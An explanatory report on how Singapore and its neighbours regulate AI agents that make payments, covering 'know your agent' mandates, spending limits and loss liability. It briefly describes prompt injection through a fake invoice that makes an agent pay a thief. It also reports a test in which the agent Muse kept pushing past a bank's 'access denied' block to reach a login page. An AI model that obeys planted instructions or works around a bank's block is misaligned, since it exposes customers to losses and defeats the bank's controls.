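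The first argument for binding rules is that automated systems can fail fast. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than US$460 million in about 45 minutes. No supervisor could have stepped in in time, so only controls already running inside the firm could have helped. An AI agent with access to payments or trading could fail just as quickly.

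Both sides can cite the Knight case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already had a binding rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated orders before they reached the market. The rule didn't prevent the loss, but it gave the SEC a specific requirement to enforce, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight US$12 million. If a Singapore bank's agent failed in the same way in early 2027, the bank would have broken no AI rule, and the Guidelines wouldn't yet apply. MAS would have to rely on its technology risk notices and general powers.

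Voluntary controls also put careful banks at a disadvantage. Checkpoints slow agents down and reviewers cost money, so a bank that skips both can process payments faster and more cheaply, at least until something goes wrong. Customers or other banks may then bear some of the loss.

A short list of binding rules would address this without depending on how the agents work. The rules could require a register of agents, a written mandate for each one, a way to stop it at once, and a log that staff can't edit undetected. An examiner can check all four in an afternoon. MAS could put them in its technology risk notice, which it is already amending. Specific numbers, such as a limit of S$10,000 or the 1% of actions that go to a person, are better left to principles.

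## AI agents that act for customers and companies

A bank can test, list and switch off its own agents, but not an agent that a customer has chosen. For example, if Wei Ling, a bank customer in Singapore, asks an assistant on her phone to pay her electricity bill, that assistant runs on another company's computers. SAFR's checks start from the bank's own register of agents, which doesn't include her assistant.

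Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in Singapore in October 2026 (Koh and Chee, 2026, *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*). Muse can book plane tickets and make reservations.

### Three things a bank can't see

The simplest way for an AI agent to reach a bank account is to log in as the customer. The customer gives the agent a username and password, and the agent types them into the bank's website. If it can read the customer's messages, it may also be able to get the one-time password. The bank receives a correct login and may have no sign that software sent it.

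The bank doesn't know whose agent it is dealing with. The login could come from Wei Ling's assistant or from a thief's software using a stolen password. The bank also doesn't know what the agent is allowed to do. Wei Ling may have told it to pay only the electricity bill, but her password lets it do almost anything she can do, including adding new payees.

A bank cannot tell whether a customer's AI agent is following instructions. A payment of S$1,800 to a contractor looks the same whether the customer asked for it or the agent misread S$180. Attackers can also cause payments the customer didn't request through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

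MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun described these problems in his speech *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026) on 19 November. He advised consumers not to give AI agents their login details, because there isn't enough assurance that agents will act safely and within their instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). He also asked who is responsible when an agent gets a transaction wrong.

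Three other Singapore agencies, responsible for cyber security, government technology and the media and telecoms industry, had given similar advice on 6 November. According to *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026), they recommended keeping agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts. They also told users not to rely on chat instructions alone to limit an agent, because it may not follow them consistently. If Wei Ling wants her agent to spend no more than S$200, a limit in her bank's settings would be more reliable than an instruction typed in the chat.

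Koh and Chee report that OCBC and Standard Chartered block outside AI agents, while DBS discourages customers from giving them login details. When the reporters told the agent Muse to open an OCBC account, it reached an "access denied" page. It kept trying without further prompting, got to the login page and asked for the user's credentials. This was one test, and the agent didn't get into an account, but it suggests that blocking is unreliable. DBS has seen no unauthorised access by outside agents, but this is reassuring only if the bank can tell an agent from a customer.

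If a bank blocks an agent because it identifies itself honestly, the agent's developer also has less reason to keep it identifiable.

### The "know your agent" protocol

MAS's answer is a common protocol, or set of rules for exchanging information, between customers' agents and financial institutions. Its name, "know your agent", echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account. The protocol belongs to the next phase of SAFR, and Goh lists what it would tell a bank:

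- who the agent is and whom it represents
- what authority the customer has given it
- what mandate it operates under
- where it comes from and how reliable it is

The bank would use this information to decide what the agent may do and on what terms. It could also open a separate secure channel for agents, so they no longer have to log in as people.

Digital signatures are one way to build this. Wei Ling would open her bank's app and approve a mandate allowing one named agent to pay her electricity company up to S$200 a month until June. The app would sign the mandate with a secret key stored on her phone. The agent would attach the mandate to each payment request and sign the request with its own key. The bank would check both signatures, compare the payment with the mandate, and check that Wei Ling hadn't withdrawn the mandate. A thief with only her password would have neither key, and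 the agent couldn't raise its own limit without invalidating her signature.

This would establish whose agent it is and what it may do, but would only partly show whether the agent is following its instructions. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date, an error that a bank would not detect by checking the budget.

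Information on an agent's reliability is also hard to get right. A developer's own figures are weak evidence, so someone independent would have to test the agent. Since developers update their agents, the protocol would need to include a version number and a test date, and banks would have to decide how old a test they will accept.

Payment firms are also developing frameworks for AI agents. In April 2026 MetaComp, a Singapore payment firm, released a "Know Your Agent" framework for others to adopt, according to Blockhead's *Singapore's MetaComp rolls out AI agent governance framework for financial institutions, regulators* (2026). The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026) reports that the three companies began work in September on a framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's trusted agents,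 while each keeps its own approval process. They are collaborating through BuildFin.ai, a platform that MAS convenes, so their framework and MAS's protocol may well converge.

A common standard would save a lot of work. If ten developers each connected separately to 30 banks, they would need 300 connections. With one protocol, each firm would build its side once, for a total of 40 implementations. But banks need more from the protocol than card networks do, because a card network mainly has to decide whether to allow a purchase, while a bank may also have to decide whether an agent can sell shares or change the phone number on an account.

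### A company's treasury agent

MAS also plans a sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute where banks would test agents that move digital money. The sandbox supports one of three national AI missions for finance that MAS's chairman set out on 18 November (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). The other two missions cover financial crime and lending to smaller businesses.

The sandbox starts with company treasury management and payment services. A company's treasury keeps enough cash in the right accounts to pay what the company owes. Goh describes an agent that would monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills, decide when and where to move money, and transfer it using tokenised deposits. These are ordinary bank deposits recorded as digital tokens, which software can transfer under set conditions. In the payments trial, customers' agents could also use stablecoins, which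 are privately issued tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency. The banks and payment firms would verify each agent's identity and authority, and apply their own risk controls, before carrying out its instructions.

In the treasury trial, the company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its controls and the terms on which it accepts each instruction. The company knows which bills matter and how much cash it can spare, while the bank knows whether a recipient's account has appeared in fraud reports. A payment has to satisfy both the company's mandate and the bank's requirements, so the stricter limit applies.

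Suppose a furniture importer lets its agent pay at most S$50,000 at a time and S$200,000 a day. One morning the agent proposes five supplier payments of S$45,000 each.

| Payment | Amount | Within S$50,000? | Total for the day if paid | Within S$200,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S$45,000 | Yes | S$45,000 | Yes |
| 2 | S$45,000 | Yes | S$90,000 | Yes |
| 3 | S$45,000 | Yes | S$135,000 | Yes |
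| 4 | S$45,000 | Yes | S$180,000 | Yes |
| 5 | S$45,000 | Yes | S$225,000 | No |

A bank that checked only single payments would make all five and break the mandate by S$25,000. The excess could be far larger, because an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. One payment of S$45,000 a minute for an hour comes to S$2.7 million, and every payment would be within the single-payment limit. Splitting a bill is also an easy way to avoid that limit. The five payments could all be parts of one S$225,000 invoice that the company wanted a person to approve.

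The bank has to reserve each amount as soon as it starts checking the payment, so that the next check includes it in the total. Otherwise, suppose the bank has made three payments totalling S$135,000, and the fourth and fifth arrive at the same instant. If two computers each look up the total, both will get S$135,000, calculate a new total of S$180,000, and approve the payment.

The mandate should also define a day. If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent could pay S$180,000 at 11.50 p.m. and another S$180,000 at 12.10 a.m. Counting all payments in the previous 24 hours towards the limit would prevent this.

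Each bank can total only the payments made from its own accounts. If the importer gives three banks the same S$200,000 daily mandate, the agent could pay out S$600,000 in a day without any bank seeing a breach. Only the importer can see all its accounts, so it should either divide the S$200,000 among its banks or track the total itself.

The bank's own controls can change which payments go through. Suppose it holds any first payment above S$30,000 to a new recipient, and the fourth supplier is new. The bank holds that payment, so the fifth brings the total to only S$180,000 and goes ahead. If the finance chief then releases the fourth, the total would reach S$225,000, so the bank has to check the daily limit again.

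A limit can also block the most urgent payment. If the agent reaches its limit after paying four bills due next week, it can't pay a fifth due that day, so the company pays late even though the mandate worked. The agent needs an instruction to pay the most urgent bills first, and someone at the company should get a message when it reaches the limit.

### Who bears the loss in Singapore

Singapore's main text is MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines, whose current version took effect on 16 December 2024. OCBC's *e-Payments user protection guidelines* explains that the MAS guidelines cover accounts held by individuals and sole proprietors. The furniture importer would therefore have to rely on its contract with the bank unless it is a sole proprietorship.

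Suppose Wei Ling's agent reads a fake invoice with hidden instructions and sends S$1,800 to a thief. If she had met all her duties under the Guidelines and the bank was not at fault, she would not be liable for the first S$1,000 of an unauthorised payment caused by an independent third party. The Guidelines don't guarantee that she would recover the other S$800. The bank could also argue that the payment was authorised, since she had authorised the agent.

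A customer is in a weaker position if she gave the agent her password. Customers must not voluntarily disclose an access code to any third party, and the S$1,000 protection doesn't apply if the loss arises from such a breach. If the bank finds that recklessness was the primary cause, she is liable up to the transaction or daily limit on her account, according to MariBank's *e-Payment User Protection Guidelines*. MAS's public warning makes it harder for her to argue she didn't know the risk.

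The answer may depend on whether an agent is a third party or an extension of the customer. Koh and Chee quote DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, as saying that every bank now has to look at its terms and conditions to decide which it is.

Simple mistakes fit the rules even less well. If the agent pays the right contractor S$1,800 instead of S$180, there is no thief and the bank has done nothing wrong. A bank should make reasonable efforts to help recover money sent to the wrong recipient, though it isn't expected to succeed every time. Here the recipient is the right one, so Wei Ling has to ask the contractor to return the extra S$1,620.

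Banks face supervisory pressure to follow these Guidelines, as they do with the AI Guidelines, but a contract can bind customers to them. Citibank's *Revisions to E-Payments User Protection Guidelines effective 16 December 2024* (2024) tells customers that they have agreed to observe the duties under their account terms. Wei Ling may therefore have a firmer obligation to protect her password than the bank has to follow the part written for banks.

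Many of the protections assume that a person is paying. The Guidelines define account users as persons. Before making an online transfer, a bank must show the amount and recipient on screen so that the user can check them, but an agent can approve the payment without checking. Before a risky step such as adding a payee, the bank explains the risks, and a user who proceeds counts as having understood them. If the agent clicked, Wei Ling probably did not understand the risks. Alerts after a payment still work if she reads them herself and the agent can't delete them.

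Singapore's separate framework for sharing scam losses has the same problem. It requires banks and telecom companies that fail in specific duties to pay victims of certain phishing scams, and Allen & Gledhill (2024) explains that the banks' duties came from the payment Guidelines. The framework's model case is a person who types a password into a fake website, and it isn't clear that it would cover someone whose agent did the typing.

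Wei Ling could try to hold someone other than the bank responsible. A Singapore lawyer, Sumyutha Sivamani, told Koh and Chee that bots aren't legal entities, and that responsibility could fall on the consumer, the AI company or the merchant. The merchant will often have a good defence. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software. This approach worked because the software followed fixed rules, but a language model's developer usually can't know what the model will buy.

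### Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand

Malaysia's clearest rules concern cards. Under BNM's card policies, a cardholder isn't liable for an unauthorised payment made at a shop with a PIN unless, for example, they acted fraudulently, reported the problem late or voluntarily disclosed the PIN to another person. An AI agent isn't a person, but a bank would surely argue that disclosing the PIN to the company running it counts. If an agent overpays by bank transfer, the customer can rely on section 73 of the Contracts Act 1950, which requires someone who receives money by mistake to return it, but the customer still has to find the recipient and get the money back.

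Indonesia's POJK 22/2023 is less help here than with a bank's own chatbot, because a customer's agent is neither the bank's staff nor its supplier. A bank can also defend itself by proving that the customer was at fault. However, Article 21 of Indonesia's 2008 law on electronic information and transactions covers deals made through an "electronic agent", meaning a system that acts automatically. It makes the agent's operator responsible for the legal consequences, unless the loss came from the user's negligence. The drafters had much simpler software in mind, and a developer could argue that the customer is the operator, but the article still gives Budi a better starting point against the developer than Wei Ling has.

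Thailand's Electronic Transactions Act of 2001 treats a message as the sender's own if it came from a system that the sender had set up to work automatically. A customer therefore probably can't disown a payment instruction that their agent sent to a bank. A 2025 decree on technology crime makes banks, phone companies and social media platforms share victims' losses if they failed to meet the required standards. It could help a victim whose agent was tricked by a thief, but it wasn't written for an agent's own mistakes.

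| Country | Main protection | Main difficulty with a customer's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | First S$1,000 of some unauthorised payments, or the full loss if the bank is at fault | Sharing a password breaches the customer's duties |
| Malaysia | Limits on liability for unauthorised card payments | The rules ask whether the holder disclosed the PIN to a person |
| Indonesia | Bank answers for its own people and suppliers, operator answers for an electronic agent | The customer may count as negligent or as the operator |
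| Thailand | Shared liability for technology crime | The agent's message may count as the customer's own |

Disputes over card payments may be simpler to resolve, because card networks have their own procedures for them. Visa will apply its existing procedures to payments by agents and has not yet changed them, according to Chee (2026), in *AXS, Visa and Mastercard partner to let AI agents pay bills*. Visa also plans to keep a tamper-proof record of each step an agent takes towards a payment, which could help show whether the agent was at fault. A similar record would help a company's directors if they had to explain why they gave an agent such a wide mandate.

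### How much freedom to allow

Ravi Menon, who ran MAS until the end of 2023, wants strict limits on agents that manage clients' money. In a speech to wealth managers on 17 November, he said agents can decide and trade so quickly that existing safeguards may not contain the risks (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He noted that a family that hires an outside portfolio manager sets boundaries without approving every trade, and asked why an AI agent should have looser ones.

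The comparison with a portfolio manager supports giving an AI agent a written mandate, but it doesn't imply that a person must approve every action. If anything, the case for limits is stronger for agents. A portfolio manager usually has a licence that can be revoked and an employer that can be sued. Agents built on one model might also all sell the same shares at the same time, which human managers are unlikely to do.

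At about the same time, Minister of State Alvin Tan said the government wants guardrails in finance that are proportionate to risk. GFTN's *Keynote Speech by Alvin Tan, Minister of State, Singapore* (2026) summarises an earlier speech in which he warned that finance was moving from AI that helps people decide to AI that starts deciding for them. Chia also said that greater discretion and impact call for stronger controls. So Menon and the government differ mostly in emphasis. Both would probably let an agent pay a phone bill but want much stronger controls before it managed someone's retirement savings.

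Payment firms are building services for AI agents. AsiaOne's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT could shop and pay for users through Visa's network. In September, Ant International introduced a business account that lets agents move money within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). In Singapore, Chee reports, Visa and Mastercard are working with the payment company AXS to let agents pay more than 800 billing organisations, including hospitals, power companies and the police.

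In the version Visa demonstrated, the customer confirms the amount and card, then approves the payment with a face scan. Instead of the card number, the agent gets a token tied to the customer's device and a code that works for one transaction. Visa blocks the payment if the amount differs from the one the customer approved. Requiring the customer to approve every bill deals with most of the three problems, but a customer who approves 30 payments a month with a glance at the phone may soon stop checking the amounts.

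Businesses may not accept that many manual approvals. Visa is also piloting agents that pay business invoices without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The limits in the mandate then have to guard against unauthorized payments, as the face scan does for consumers.

The strongest argument for allowing agents is that customers already use them, even where they have no safe channel. If a bank only blocks agents, some customers will share passwords with them in secret. However, the rules on losses haven't been updated for agents, so customers may bear the cost of early mistakes, which is the strongest reason for caution. Small payments to a fixed list of billers are a sensible place to start, because the possible loss is limited and the recipient is easy to find. Instant transfers to new recipients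 should come much later.

The plans of other regulators in the region are less clear. BNM, OJK, Bank Indonesia and the BOT may wait for MAS's results before planning their own protocol or sandbox. Bank Indonesia could build on SNAP, its 2021 national standard for connecting banks and payment firms. SNAP already lets approved firms start payments for customers through a dedicated connection, but it would need extra fields for an agent's identity and mandate.

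Waiting is risky because payments cross borders. Singapore linked its instant payment system to Thailand's in 2021 and to Malaysia's in 2023, so Wei Ling's agent could pay a shop in Bangkok or Johor Bahru within seconds. If it paid the wrong shop, her bank in Singapore would have to ask a foreign bank for help, and that bank might be unable to tell that an agent had sent the money.
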